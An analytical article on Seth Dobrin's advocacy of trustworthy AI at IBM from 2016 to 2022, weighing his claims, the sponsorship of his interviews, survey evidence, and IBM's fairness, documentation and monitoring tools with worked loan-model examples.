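# Seth Dobrin on trustworthy AI at IBM, 2016–2022

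## Dobrin's roles at IBM and the record of what Dobrin said

Seth Dobrin, a geneticist by training, worked at IBM from November 2016 to the summer of 2022 and became its first Global Chief AI Officer in February 2021. In talks, interviews and articles, Dobrin came to argue that a lack of trust, more than any shortcoming of the technology, was holding back artificial intelligence in companies. *Trustworthy AI*, the abstract of a talk for the chip industry's trade association, SEMI, places the biggest barrier to adoption in AI ethics, the governance of data and AI, and the lack of an inclusive and diverse "ecosystem" around them. In a May 2021 interview published in SiliconANGLE's *AI builds its future at the edge to enable even faster business* (2021), Dobrin tied trust to five properties that a system must have together: transparency, fairness, explainability, robustness and privacy.

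In the May 2021 interview, Dobrin meant the trust of businesses in a system's outputs, but when he spoke to Hyperight, a company that runs data conferences, he meant the trust of society at large, which he said would not accept AI it could not trust. When Hyperight asked what made trustworthy AI hard for organizations, he first cited companies that had no clear strategy for their data or AI, then data kept in silos where nobody could use it. He had been making those complaints since 2018, before he said much about trust.

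### Career

Dobrin holds a PhD in molecular and statistical genetics from Arizona State University, as the Responsible AI Institute (2022) noted when it hired him. In SiliconANGLE's *Building predictive data analytics models is now a team sport* (2018), Dobrin recalled building statistical models that served only to predict one thing. He contrasted them with machine learning, which companies were using to follow how a customer's behavior changes over time.

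In September 2016 Dobrin, then director of digital strategies at the seed and agrochemical company Monsanto, spoke at an IBM summit in Boston for chief data officers. In SiliconANGLE's *How to position the CDO role to best use data* (2016), IBM executive Gene Kolker distinguished the chief data officer, who manages how a company uses its data, from the older post of chief information officer, who manages how it uses its computing. Two months after the summit, Dobrin joined IBM as vice president and chief data officer for IBM Analytics, according to *Seth Dobrin, PhD* (2018), a short biography from the Qatar Computing Research Institute (QCRI).

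SiliconANGLE's *IBM Analytics helps Niagara Bottling shrink wrap using data science* (2018) reported that Dobrin spent much of the first year visiting customers and found that they wanted help applying data science. IBM responded with the Data Science Elite team, which helped clients build their first models for free. QCRI dates the team's founding to late 2017, and IBM presented it to the public in March 2018.

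Corinium Intelligence's *Top 100 Data Innovator 2022* dates Dobrin's appointment as IBM's Global Chief AI Officer to February 2021. ITWeb's *Seth Dobrin* describes the job as defining IBM's AI strategy and getting the company to follow it, with a focus on automation, AI that understands the language of business, and trustworthy AI. Dobrin also sat on IBM's AI Ethics Board, an internal body that reviewed proposed uses of AI and could require teams to change them.

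The month Dobrin left IBM is uncertain. He was still speaking as its chief AI officer at a conference in mid-June 2022, which The Next Web's *IBM's human-centered approach is the only big tech blueprint AI startups should* (2022) covered on June 20. By September 8 he had left and founded Qantm AI, a consultancy in Dubai, according to its press release, GetNews' *Seth Dobrin PhD departs from IBM after serving as their first ever* (2022). On November 9 the Responsible AI Institute, a nonprofit that assesses and certifies AI systems, named him president. He had advised the institute since April 2021, according to AI Business' *Former IBM AI Chief on New Nonprofit Role, Responsible AI Outlook*, so for more than a year he promoted IBM's tools for trustworthy AI while advising an organization that meant to judge such claims independently.

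### One loan model, from pilot to production

Suppose a bank wants software to help it decide who gets a loan. It has records of 50,000 past loans, each with the borrower's income, debts and years in the same job, and whether the borrower repaid. A learning algorithm adjusts numerical weights until its predictions match the known outcomes as closely as possible. The result is a model, a program that has learned from data to make predictions or recommendations. For a new applicant, it might return a 92 percent chance of repayment, and the bank might approve everyone above 85 percent.

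The bank first pilots the model on a few hundred applications at one branch, where loan officers still make every decision, and compares the model's scores with their decisions. If the results look good, engineers connect the model to the bank's application system through an API, which lets other software send the model an applicant's data and get a score back. Once those scores feed real decisions, the model is in production, where many problems can arise that the pilot didn't reveal.

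One danger is bias, where a model's outputs systematically disadvantage one group. Suppose a model approves loans for 70 of every 100 men but only 50 of every 100 women, although the women would have repaid just as reliably. This can happen even if the model was never given the applicants' sex, because gaps in employment can act as a proxy for it. In Smart Talks with IBM's *How a human-centered approach is building trustworthy AI* (2021), Dobrin gave the example of mortgage lending, where the use of zip codes had produced bias against people of certain races. Another example was a hiring algorithm that had learned from a company's mostly male past applicants and screened women out.

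The other danger is drift, a loss of accuracy or fairness after deployment because incoming data no longer resemble the training data. If the 50,000 loans date from years of low interest rates and steady employment, the model has learned how income related to repayment in those years. When rates rise and jobs disappear, the same income is a less reliable sign of repayment, and the scores become less accurate even though the code has not changed.

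On Smart Talks with IBM, Dobrin gave a slightly different reason for monitoring. He argued that ordinary software is finished once someone has written it, whereas a machine-learning system keeps learning and adjusting itself. Some systems do, but a typical loan model stays fixed until someone retrains it, and its predictions go wrong as conditions change. Either way, someone has to keep checking the model for as long as the bank relies on it. These checks, with the rules and records that go with them, make up AI governance.

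Almost everything Dobrin discussed at IBM was AI of this predictive kind. VentureBeat's *IBM's elite data science squad has kickstarted AI for more than 100* (2019) described a model that predicted which cash machines were about to fail at the South African bank Nedbank, and another project that reduced false alarms in the bank's fraud detection. Niagara Bottling, an American water company, wanted to know how much plastic wrap a pallet needs. In May 2021 Dobrin talked about banks that scored card payments for fraud on the same mainframe that processed them, and the Hyperight interview centered on a North American retailer that worried about bias in its hiring models.

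Dobrin said little about chatbots like today's. At the June 2022 conference he called OpenAI's text generator GPT-3 and image generator DALL-E 2 "toys", but said IBM was building its own large general models from more carefully chosen data. In the Corinium Intelligence interview, though, he expected large language models to find real production uses during 2022. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, after Dobrin had left IBM. His claims about trust therefore concern models that score, rank and forecast, and do not necessarily apply to systems that generate text.

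### Who paid for the interviews

IBM published part of the record itself. In *Helping Data Science Flourish*, a post on an IBM blog, Dobrin (2018) introduced the Data Science Elite team and closed by inviting readers to contact their IBM sales team. In 2021, Dobrin and Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy officer, set out the company's approach to trustworthy AI on the IBM newsroom site. Dobrin was also a guest on Making Data Simple, a podcast hosted by an IBM vice president for technical sales. These sources are good evidence of what Dobrin and IBM wanted to say, but they do little to show that any of it worked.

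A second group of outlets took money from IBM. Smart Talks with IBM, where the writer Malcolm Gladwell interviewed Dobrin and Montgomery in November 2021, is labeled "paid advertisement". Its published transcript does not identify which guest is speaking, so some remarks are hard to attribute. IBM also sponsored *The Practical Business Case for AI Governance*, an episode of The AI in Business Podcast. theCUBE, SiliconANGLE's video studio, interviewed Dobrin at IBM events in 2018, 2019 and 2021. It disclosed that it was a paid media partner for those events, but said that sponsors had no editorial control. Its April 2018 interview, at an event that did not carry IBM's name and was apparently run by another company, has no such notice.

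The money did not prevent awkward questions, but it may have made them easier to pass over. In SiliconANGLE's *Q&A* (2019), the host, Dave Vellante, asked for client successes or "not-so-successes". The condensed answer describes promising work for ExxonMobil and mentions no failures. Six months later, Dobrin told VentureBeat, which disclosed no payment, that some 12-week projects had taken 24 weeks because clients' data were not ready, and that the Nedbank repair model had at first pursued the wrong goal. Even in that interview, the judgment that almost all the projects had succeeded was Dobrin's own.

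The interviews with no disclosed payment come mostly from the trade press and vary widely in independence. Tech Wire Asia (2021) is the least independent. Several of Dobrin's answers there match the newsroom article by Dobrin and Montgomery nearly word for word, including a sentence that gives Regions Bank and ESPN Fantasy Football as examples, so the two count as one statement. Hyperight interviewed Dobrin in connection with its own conference, Corinium Intelligence profiled people it had chosen for a list of top innovators, and The Next Web ran an admiring opinion piece. These circumstances don't make the quotations unreliable, but even an unpaid interviewer may leave a claim unchallenged.

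The September 15, 2021 episode of *Eye on A.I.*, a podcast by the longtime New York Times journalist Craig S. Smith, should be the most important independent interview because it covers the tools Dobrin was promoting. The episode page has no transcript, only a one-sentence description of Dobrin discussing IBM's tools for making models more trustworthy, fair and explainable. The page for EqualAI's *How do you establish a human-centered approach to data and AI* is similarly brief, but it mentions that Dobrin explains how a doctorate in genetics helps with work on AI.

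Dobrin's press release of September 2022 lists theCUBE, Smart Talks with IBM and the AI in Business podcast, alongside Eye on A.I., among the programs that had interviewed him. It does not mention that IBM had paid or sponsored any of them.

### From getting value to earning trust

In 2018 Dobrin criticized companies for wasting money on data science. The March blog post said that more than two-thirds of companies failed to get value from their data work, citing "some studies" that it did not name, and blamed a habit of treating data science as a research project. In TechTarget's *How IBM's data science team quickens users' AI projects*, he complained that most large companies hired a group of data scientists with no strategy for them and no idea how to put their work into operation. He said no manufacturer would buy a machine that way, and he feared that within two years these companies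 would find they had nothing to show for the money.

In the June 2019 interview with Vellante, trust means getting executives to give up their preconceptions and let data guide large decisions. The VentureBeat interview that December is about choosing the right problem, getting data in order and putting a model into production, with one passing mention of a tool for governing models afterwards. Neither interview treats fairness or public trust as the obstacle.

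The one clear exception came in April 2018, weeks before the European Union's data protection law, the GDPR, took effect. Dobrin told SiliconANGLE that a company must be able to explain to an auditor how it had used analytics to reach a decision, and that this would matter more as companies took up deep learning. Explainability was therefore part of the argument early on, but Dobrin presented it as a legal duty and not yet as something adoption depended on.

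By the spring of 2021, Dobrin was talking about trust in AI. He explained on Smart Talks with IBM that the word's meaning had changed. About ten years earlier, he said, trust had meant knowing whether the model had given the right answer. No tools could explain an answer, so teams ran contests to show that the model did at least as well as a person. Then models began to affect people's lives directly, cases such as the one involving mortgages came to light, and the social justice movement of the preceding two years increased the concern. Dobrin and Montgomery also pointed to the AI law that the European Union had proposed in April 2021.

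A simpler cause is Dobrin's change of job. He told Corinium Intelligence that IBM had narrowed its AI strategy to language, automation and trust, and that trustworthy AI was the first area around which he had brought the company's divisions together. He also said he had spent most of his career working on human-centered AI, which starts from the people who will use a system and those it will affect. The 2018 and 2019 interviews show little sign of this beyond his insistence on having the right people in the room, though it may well be true.

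In the Hyperight interview, Dobrin was still explaining why companies got less from AI than they expected, but now attributed this to their treating AI as a technical challenge when it was a human one. Dobrin cited a Gartner finding that 18 percent of chief executives in 2021 saw AI as the technology with the most impact on their industry, down from 29 percent a year before. These figures show lower expectations, but not that distrust was the reason.

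By May 2022 Dobrin was more optimistic. In VentureBeat's *Rising AI adoption is also enabling sustainability, new IBM research finds* (2022), he described adoption as being at a "tipping point" and noted that more than half of the organizations in a new survey had sped up their use of AI over the previous two years. The survey, commissioned by IBM (2022), put adoption at 35 percent, four points higher than in 2021. Distrust could still be slowing adoption, but this increase isn't evidence that it is.

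### The exit interview

AI Business spoke to Dobrin in late 2022 at a Responsible AI Institute event in New York. He called leaving IBM an incredibly difficult decision and had only praise for the company. He said regulation was "going to be required". He had also favored regulation while at IBM, but he described it in the company's terms, calling for the tightest controls on the riskiest uses and warning against stifling innovation.

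The institute had developed assessments that an outside auditor could use to certify an AI system, but Dobrin conceded that not many organizations were ready for such an audit. The institute had therefore adapted the assessments so that a company could check itself first or have a second party check its work, much as software companies do with SOC 2, a standard audit of how they protect customers' data. A pilot on automated lending in Canada was still finishing.

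## What Dobrin meant by trustworthy AI

### The five properties

Dobrin gave his fullest definitions of the five properties to Hyperight. They are short, and most are too imprecise to check a model against.

Dobrin said AI is explainable when "people can understand how decisions are made and what determining factors were included." For the loan model, that means telling a rejected applicant that her debts were too high for her income. He described transparency as sharing information with stakeholders. That information concerns the model as a whole, such as what data it learned from, who tested it and where it tends to fail. A bank can provide explainability or transparency without the other. It could publish the full history of a model that combines so many variables that nobody can say why it rejected a particular applicant. It could also give every applicant a clear reason but hide that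 nobody had tested the model on people under 25.

IBM mixed up transparency and explainability. Dobrin and Montgomery wrote that AI FactSheets, IBM's records of how its developers built and tested a model, make AI "more explainable". The World Economic Forum's *3 lessons from IBM on designing responsible, ethical AI* (2021) lists the same FactSheets as a tool for transparency. NIST, the US standards agency, distinguished the two more carefully that October. Its *Draft taxonomy AI risk* (2021) treats transparency as having enough information to judge whether a system complies with the rules, and explainability as being able to easily understand how it operates.

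Dobrin called a model fair when "the proper monitors and safeguards are in place to mitigate bias". This describes precautions, and a bank could take them all and still put women at a disadvantage. Under a stricter definition, a model is fair only if its outputs don't systematically disadvantage a group. A model can be equally accurate for two groups and still fail to meet this definition. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for loans, and 80 in each group would repay. The model makes ten mistakes in each group, so it is 90 percent accurate for both. But its mistakes with men are all approvals of people who will default, and its mistakes with women are all rejections of people who would have repaid. It therefore approves 90 men and 70 women. Deciding by coin toss would treat the two groups alike, but it would be useless to the bank because it wouldn't predict who will repay.

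Dobrin considered a system robust if it could withstand threats that would bias it or make it less accurate, such as applicants who learn which false answers raise their scores. He took privacy to mean safeguarding people's data at every stage, and called it the backbone of all AI governance.

Dobrin's list leaves out safety, accountability, and being "valid and reliable", which NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023) includes. "Valid and reliable" roughly means that the system does its job. Robustness, as Dobrin used the term, protects a model's accuracy but doesn't require the model to be accurate in the first place.

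### When two properties conflict

Dobrin told SiliconANGLE that trust needs all five properties together. This is a strong claim, because increasing one property can reduce another.

Privacy and fairness can conflict. The bank can't discover that its model approves 70 percent of men and 50 percent of women unless it knows which applicants are women. But *Responsible Use of Technology* (Ganapini, 2021) quotes IBM's privacy pledge that companies should collect only necessary data, and the bank doesn't need an applicant's sex to predict repayment. Asking for it would also give the bank sensitive information about every applicant, which could leak or end up in the model.

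The bank could soften the conflict by counting fairness testing as a necessary purpose and keeping the data in a separate file that the model never reads, but applicants would still have given up some privacy. *The AI ethics trust engine*, an October 2025 study from the IBM Institute for Business Value, describes a financial firm that used a different method. Its reviewers asked whether each of the 165 features in a credit-scoring model could plausibly affect a person's ability to repay, and removed three that had no causal link. Such a review needs no data on sex, but it can't reveal whether the remaining 162 features together put women at a disadvantage.

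*AI ethics in action*, published by the IBM Institute for Business Value in March 2022, acknowledges a second conflict, in which explainability has to be balanced against robustness, by which it means accuracy. A scorecard with six questions is easy to explain, but a model with hundreds of variables may predict better. NIST's framework likewise states that trustworthy AI "requires balancing" its characteristics.

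Dobrin's claim is more plausible if the five properties are minimums, each good enough for the use in question, because few systems would have all five at full strength. His remarks lend some support to both readings. On Smart Talks with IBM he wanted AI to be "as fair as possible" and likewise as explainable, robust and privacy-preserving as possible, which doesn't help a company that has to choose among them. He gave companies a starting point when he told Corinium Intelligence that the people a system affects and the problem it solves determine which biases its designers should worry about, what explanations they should provide and how much privacy and robustness it needs.

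### Human-centered AI and IBM's three principles

Dobrin used "human-centered AI" to mean asking those questions about people. Designers consider the system's users and the people it will affect, and they also ask why anyone is building it and whose life it would make "better, cheaper or faster". For the loan model, the user is the loan officer, who needs to see enough of the reasoning to overrule a bad score, and the person affected is the applicant, who needs a reason they can act on. IBM included these questions in a design method called Enterprise Design Thinking for Data and AI.

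Dobrin went further when he told Hyperight that stakeholders take part in every stage, from development to monitoring. Giving applicants a say is harder than thinking about them, and he gave no example of people helping to design a model that would judge them. In the same answer, the "human needs" a model should support are those of the organization.

The five properties were supposed to put three older IBM principles into practice. One is that AI should augment human expertise and judgment, not replace them. Another is that data and the insights drawn from it belong to their creator. The last is that AI must be transparent, explainable and, as Dobrin put it to Hyperight, "free of harmful and inappropriate bias". In their article, Dobrin and Montgomery ask only that AI "mitigate against" such bias, which a company could achieve.

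The principle about data mostly protects business customers. "IBM clients' data is their data," IBM wrote in its statement of the principles. A bank can be sure that IBM won't claim its loan records, but the principle does nothing for the borrowers. IBM has since reworded it as a call for responsible collection, sharing and use of data, which at least covers the borrowers. On the principle that AI should augment people, one of the two guests on Smart Talks with IBM conceded that AI was eliminating some jobs as well as creating others.

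### The business argument

Dobrin recommended all this to companies mainly because it would pay. His argument has four steps:

1. Companies are getting less from AI than they expected.
2. The cause is missing trust, because companies treat AI as a technical problem and not a human one.
3. Governance supplies the trust.
4. Companies that govern their AI will therefore have an advantage over those that don't.

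Dobrin's evidence for the disappointment was a fall from 29 to 18 percent in the share of chief executives who ranked AI first for its impact on their industry. The research firm Gartner ran the survey, questioning 465 executives between July and December 2020, during the pandemic. AI still came first among the technologies they named, according to Gartner (2021). The question was about whole industries, so the answers don't show whether the executives' own AI projects had disappointed them. In the survey that Gartner (2023) published two years later, the figure was 21 percent. Gartner's analyst, Mark Raskino, pointed to generative AI and the fear of missing out, and did not mention trust.

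Dobrin told Tech Wire Asia that 91 percent of businesses using AI considered it critical to be able to explain its decisions, and that 86 percent agreed that consumers prefer companies that are open and ethical about their AI. Both figures come from IBM's *Global AI Adoption Index 2021* (2021), for which IBM commissioned the polling firm Morning Consult to question people with a say in IT decisions at 5,501 businesses in April 2021. The survey did not include consumers, so the 86 percent figure reflects what IT professionals believe about them.

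Respondents to the same survey most often named limited expertise (39 percent), complex and scattered data (32 percent), and a lack of tools (28 percent) as what was holding AI back. Distrust was not among the top three answers. Only 14 percent planned to spend money on monitoring and governing AI over the next 12 months. Telling a pollster that explainability is critical requires no commitment, so the spending plans are the better guide to what these companies cared about.

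Other evidence suggests that AI can spread without much trust. VentureBeat's *One third of organizations are using AI, IBM survey finds* (2021) cited a Boston Consulting Group survey of 1,000 enterprises, in which fewer than half of those using AI at scale had fully mature "responsible" AI. People also use social media platforms, even though only 43 percent of the 14,526 adults IBM's researchers surveyed in July 2021 gave those platforms an A or a B for responsible use of technology.

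Finally, Dobrin said that 79 percent of chief executives were prepared to put AI ethics into practice, but less than a quarter of organizations had done so. These figures come from *AI ethics in action*, for which IBM and the research firm Oxford Economics surveyed 1,200 executives in 22 countries in 2021. The gap is real, but it measures only adoption, and a company can neglect AI ethics and still do well out of AI. Dobrin said only that a broad ethics strategy "may" bring a competitive advantage. Companies in the study that placed more importance on AI ethics reported more trust from customers and employees, but the executives were rating their own companies. *AI ethics in action* also describes its correlations between AI strategy and results as "not necessarily causal".

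IBM's 2025 study is better evidence. Of 915 executives, 56 percent named explainability, ethics, bias or trust as a key barrier to adoption. Companies in the top quarter for the share of their AI budget spent on ethics attributed about 30 percent more operating profit to AI than companies in the bottom quarter did. But the IBM Institute for Business Value says that ethics spending explains only a modest part of AI's benefit, and that the link probably reflects how experienced a company is with AI. Companies whose AI already makes money can also afford more ethics staff. IBM's ethics board sponsored the research. Showing that trust was the cause would require following similar companies, only some of which introduced governance, and counting the projects each put into use.

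### The face-mask example

IBM's own governance centered on its AI Ethics Board, which grew out of a group of 40 colleagues whom the researcher Francesca Rossi brought together after joining IBM in 2015. Montgomery recalled on Smart Talks with IBM that the board at first had no power to decide anything, and that her job was to give it some. One board can't follow the work of 345,000 employees, so each business unit also has staff, called "focal points", who handle ethical questions.

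One of the two guests claimed that good governance "accelerates things, not stops them". The example that followed was a case IBM had faced during the pandemic, in which a company wants to check that people on its premises are wearing face masks. If the system flags that someone in the area has no mask without identifying the person, the team can go ahead. If the company wants to match the face to a known employee, the board would want to discuss it first, since the company could send a guard over instead. If the company wants to identify a stranger by searching a database without the person's consent, the answer is no.

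Only the anonymous system gets built faster, and only compared with a company where every doubtful project waits for a committee. With no governance, the team would have started just as soon. The system for matching employees takes longer because of the board, and the one for identifying strangers doesn't get built. That may well be the right result, but governance hasn't sped up either project. Montgomery's own example was IBM's Digital Health Pass, an app for sharing proof of health status, which came before the board several times.

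Governance could still save time by catching problems before a team has spent months on them. Manav Misra, the chief data officer of Regions Bank, an IBM client, made this argument in *AI ethics in action*, saying that reviewers who join a project early can give faster feedback. Neither Misra nor the podcast guests gave any timings. One guest also praised the board for letting IBM take a risk in unclear cases and "clean everything up later". This is quicker, but hard to reconcile with the idea of guardrails.

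The board considered more than whether a project was legal. Once "Christina and the lawyers" had cleared a project, the next question was what would happen if the story reached the front page of the New York Times, according to a speaker who must be Dobrin, since he refers to Christina in the third person.

### The World Economic Forum case study

For outside confirmation, IBM pointed to a case study dated September 28, 2021, by the World Economic Forum and the Markkula Center, an ethics institute at Santa Clara University. Dobrin and Montgomery wrote that it "affirms IBM's leadership in trustworthy AI", and one guest on the podcast called it independent.

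The World Economic Forum's *Responsible Use of Technology* (2021) is a descriptive study of "IBM's ethics journey", meant for other companies to learn from. It belongs to a series on organizations that the Forum picked for their progress in technology ethics; Microsoft was the only earlier subject. The study describes IBM's board, training and free software toolkits, and draws three lessons: trust employees to act ethically, turn principles into working tools, and join with outside organizations. It leaves for the future how to measure whether such efforts succeed. None of the five toolkits it lists is for privacy, Dobrin's "backbone". On privacy, Ganapini's summary gives only the pledge about necessary data.

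IBM also had close ties to the Forum. It worked on several of the Forum's AI initiatives, and its chief executive co-chaired one of them, the Global AI Action Alliance. The Markkula Center for Applied Ethics' *Ethics Center, WEF Help Firms Operationalize Ethics in Technology* (2021) credits IBM as a co-creator of the "clear and proven pathway" that the study recommends. Ganapini, who praised IBM's approach, disclosed that she was collaborating with Rossi's team. She also argued that companies can be fully trustworthy only where independent bodies oversee them.

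These ties give little reason to doubt basic facts, such as that the board exists and that anyone can download the toolkits. They matter more for the claim of "leadership". Ranking IBM first would require comparing it with its rivals on a common measure, which a study of one company at a time can't do. One guest on the podcast offered a comparison, estimating that fewer than 5 percent of the companies he or she dealt with had an AI ethics board. In IBM's own 2021 survey, 36 percent of organizations were using an ethics or values advisory board for AI, although many of those boards probably dealt with other matters too.

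### Regulation, "toys" and language models

Dobrin favored risk-based regulation, which IBM called precision regulation. It meant different rules for different uses, a duty of transparency, and industry and government working out the rules together. One of the guests on Smart Talks with IBM added that responsibility should fall on whoever is closest to the risk at each stage. That is reasonable, but it also suited IBM, which sold general-purpose technology that its clients then trained for themselves. Under this principle, a bank that retrained an IBM model on its own loans would be responsible for the results.

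In the June 2022 conference interview, Dobrin advised startups to "be ready for regulations" and called GPT-3 and DALL-E 2 "toys". The Next Web agreed with the "toys" remark, saying that such models produced nonsense and hate speech and could reveal private information. Dobrin's own point was that IBM was "very stringent" about what data it would take in and make money from. A few months earlier, he had predicted that language models would find real production uses in 2022 and that companies would adapt ready-made models with small amounts of their own data. That forecast is compatible with the "toys" remark if he thought that carefully built models would succeed where GPT-3 had not.

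The earlier forecast has held up much better. On June 21, 2022, the day after The Next Web's article appeared, GitHub put Copilot, a coding assistant that ran on a descendant of GPT-3, on general sale. ChatGPT followed in November. IBM launched its generative AI platform, watsonx, in 2023, along with the Granite family of language models, so the project Dobrin had described became a product. The IBM Institute for Business Value's *The enterprise guide to AI governance* later said generative AI had gone "from novelty to business necessity" in under two years.

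Executives' survey answers suggest that distrust slowed some adoption of generative AI. *Why invest in AI ethics and governance?* (Berente, Rossi and colleagues, 2024) cites surveys in which 56 percent of executives were delaying major investments in the technology until the rules were clear. Businesses still adopted language models whose individual answers nobody could fully explain. Unless they were using systems they didn't trust, this is hard to reconcile with the claim that trust requires all five properties.

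The Next Web also predicted that IBM would become the de facto technological leader in AI under Dobrin. He left within three months, and the strongest models since then have come from other companies, mainly OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

Dobrin was right about the direction of regulation but expected it sooner than it came. The European Union's AI Act became law in 2024, and since August 2025 it has required developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data, which he had told startups to watch. But the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) that an amendment had postponed the Act's requirements for high-risk uses, which include credit scoring and hiring, to December 2027 and August 2028, more than five years after Dobrin's warning.

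## How IBM's fairness, documentation and monitoring tools work

Dobrin promoted these tools but did not build them. IBM Research wrote AI Fairness 360 (AIF360), a free toolkit for measuring and reducing bias, and devised FactSheets, a way to document models. It also developed the method that Watson OpenScale, IBM's commercial monitoring service, used to correct biased outputs. AIF360 and FactSheets date from 2018, more than two years before Dobrin became Chief AI Officer.

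### AI Fairness 360

*AI Fairness 360* (Bellamy, Dey and colleagues, 2018) introduced a toolkit with more than 70 measures of fairness and nine algorithms for reducing bias. Two of the simplest measures compare how often two groups get a favorable outcome.

Suppose the bank trains its loan model on 1,000 past decisions by its loan officers, who approved 300 of 500 men and 200 of 500 women. The model will tend to repeat this gap in approval rates. The statistical parity difference is the women's rate minus the men's, or 0.40 − 0.60 = −0.20, where 0 would mean equal rates. Disparate impact is the women's rate divided by the men's, or 0.40 / 0.60 ≈ 0.67, where 1 would mean equal rates. Many toolkits treat a disparate impact below 0.8 as a sign of bias.

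AIF360's algorithms can change the training data, the way the model learns, or its outputs. Reweighing, a method that Faisal Kamiran and Toon Calders published in 2012, changes the training data. It leaves every record as it is but makes some records count for more than others:

weight = P(group) × P(outcome) / P(group, outcome)

The top line is the share of records that would fall into a category if sex and outcome were unrelated, and the bottom line is the actual share. Half the applicants are women and the officers approved half of all applicants, so approved women should make up 0.5 × 0.5 = 25 percent of the records. They make up only 20 percent, so each counts as 0.25 / 0.20 = 1.25 records.

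| Category | Records | Weight | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved men | 300 | 0.83 | 250 |
| Rejected men | 200 | 1.25 | 250 |
| Approved women | 200 | 1.25 | 250 |
| Rejected women | 300 | 0.83 | 250 |

The weighted approval rate is now 50 percent for both sexes. This doesn't guarantee a fair model, because the bank applies a cut-off to the model's scores. The trained model could give every woman a score of 50 percent, half the men 80 percent and the other half 20 percent. The average score would be 50 percent for both sexes, as in the weighted data, but a cut-off of 55 percent would approve half the men and none of the women. The bank therefore has to measure the model's decisions as well as its training data.

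Bellamy and colleagues tested all nine algorithms on public data about incomes, German credit risks and criminal reoffending, repeating each test on 25 random splits of the data. On the income data, reweighing made models noticeably fairer between races with little loss of accuracy. Another algorithm, which reverses close decisions in favor of the disadvantaged group, improved fairness considerably but made the models much less accurate. Correcting the training data helped least with the German credit records, possibly because there were only 1,000 of them.

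The user also has to choose a measure, and the measures can conflict. Suppose 80 of every 100 male applicants and 60 of every 100 female applicants would repay, and a model approves exactly those applicants. By one standard the model is fair, because it approves everyone who would repay. But its disparate impact is 60 / 80 = 0.75, which is below the threshold. The bank could equalize the approval rates only by rejecting men who would repay or approving women who would default. AIF360 can calculate both measures but can't determine which one the bank should use. Its developers acknowledged that the toolkit does "not capture the full scope of fairness in all situations."

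### The four-fifths rule

The 0.8 threshold comes from American employment guidelines. Federal agencies generally treat it as evidence of discrimination if an employer selects one group at less than four-fifths of the rate for the group with the highest rate. Watkins, McKenna and Chen (2022), in *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact*, argued that toolkits had turned this rule of thumb into something that looks like a legal test. In an American disparate impact case, a court decides which populations to compare, gives more weight to tests of statistical significance than to the four-fifths ratio, and then considers whether the employer or lender had a good business reason for the practice.

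The ratio alone can mislead because it ignores the number of cases. If a bank approved three of five men and two of five women, the ratio would be a failing 0.67, but with so few cases the gap could easily be due to chance. If it approved 300 of 500 men and 255 of 500 women, the ratio would be a passing 0.85, even though a gap that large would arise by chance less than 1 percent of the time.

An AIF360 tutorial on medical spending presented 0.8 as the threshold users would typically want. Microsoft's rival toolkit, Fairlearn, suggested no threshold, and Watkins and colleagues found a data scientist who had looked for one there, failed, and taken the 80 percent figure from AIF360 instead. IBM's researchers had already conceded much of this criticism. *FactSheets*, a 2019 paper by Arnold, Bellamy and colleagues, states that in lending there is "no immutable 80% rule" that applies regardless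 of context. Several of them had also built AIF360, so the problem was more what a hurried user would take from the tutorial than what IBM's researchers believed.

### Who uses fairness toolkits, and how

Dobrin said that many of IBM's biggest competitors used AIF360. This is hard to check because AIF360's license lets anyone use it without telling IBM. Watkins and colleagues counted about 179,000 downloads by February 2022, compared with 392,000 for Fairlearn, but download counts don't identify the users. Microsoft, Google and Amazon had all built their own fairness tools. Some of their engineers may well have tried AIF360 too, but that wouldn't mean the companies relied on it.

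RBC Borealis, the research lab of the Royal Bank of Canada, called the toolkit the most comprehensive open-source one of its kind. But the lab warned that toolkits for reducing bias require some prior expertise in fairness, which many working developers lack.

In *Landscape and Gaps in Open Source Fairness Toolkits* (2021), Lee and Jatinder Singh evaluated six toolkits to see whether such tools were fit for commercial use. They used surveys and interviews with practitioners to identify the toolkits' strengths and weaknesses. Thirunahari's summary of the study, *The Landscape and Gaps in Open Source Fairness Toolkits*, lists compatibility problems, poor integration with other tools and inadequate documentation among the field's flaws.

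Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring How Machine Learning Practitioners (Try To) Use Fairness Toolkits*, asked 11 practitioners to think aloud while trying AIF360 and Fairlearn, then ran a wider survey. Most of the 11 copied the example code. Many programmers learn new tools this way, but this example code contains ethical choices. Anyone who copies AIF360's medical-spending tutorial also copies its fairness measure and threshold, which may not suit a bank.

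IBM had seen a related problem while designing AIF360's online demonstration. In early mock-ups, users had to choose a dataset, one or two characteristics to check for bias, and one of up to five measures. Even people familiar with AI found this overwhelming, so the designers had users start by choosing only one of three datasets. A bank using the toolkit on its own data still has to choose the characteristics and measures.

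Dobrin argued that companies fail with AI because they treat a human problem as a technical one. Wong, Madaio and Merrill (2022) made a similar criticism of AI ethics toolkits in *Seeing Like a Toolkit*. They read the documentation of 27 toolkits, including AIF360, and found that most presented ethics as technical work for individual developers and data scientists. Many recommended consulting the people a system would affect, but gave little guidance on how to find those people or what to do if managers disagreed with them. Wong and colleagues credited AIF360 with stating its limits, which many toolkits didn't do. But if a data scientist uses AIF360 and finds that a model disadvantages women, the toolkit doesn't help them persuade the head of lending to delay the launch.

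### FactSheets

In an article dated December 9, Dobrin (2020) announced that IBM would build FactSheets into Watson Studio, its software for developing models, during 2021. He cited an IBM-commissioned survey by Morning Consult in which 68 percent of AI professionals at larger companies said their teams spent a medium or large amount of time documenting data and models. This is a decent argument for automating the work. He also reported that 84 percent of AI professionals thought consumers were more likely to choose a company that was open about its AI. Like the similar figure from 2021, this measures the industry's beliefs about consumers. His only example of a customer was a hypothetical telecommunications company.

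IBM's researchers had by then written FactSheets for nearly two dozen models. The uses listed by Richards, Piorkowski and colleagues (2020), in *A Methodology for Creating AI FactSheets*, include weather forecasting, translation and recognizing objects in photographs, but not lending or hiring. In their method, each person records facts while doing their own part of the work. The business owner, who asks for the model, states its purpose and sets limits on bias. The data scientist describes the data and the algorithm. A validator, who did not build the model, tests it independently, and an operations engineer reports how it performs in production. An abbreviated FactSheet for the loan model, with invented test results, might look like this:

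| Recorded by | Question | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| Business owner | What is the model for? | Advising loan officers on personal loans, not mortgages |
| Business owner | What limits apply? | Women's approval rate must be at least 0.8 of men's |
| Data scientist | What did the model learn from? | 1,000 past decisions, with an approval ratio of 0.67 before reweighing |
| Validator | How did it do on new applications? | Matched loan officers in 88 percent of 400 cases; approval ratio 0.84 |
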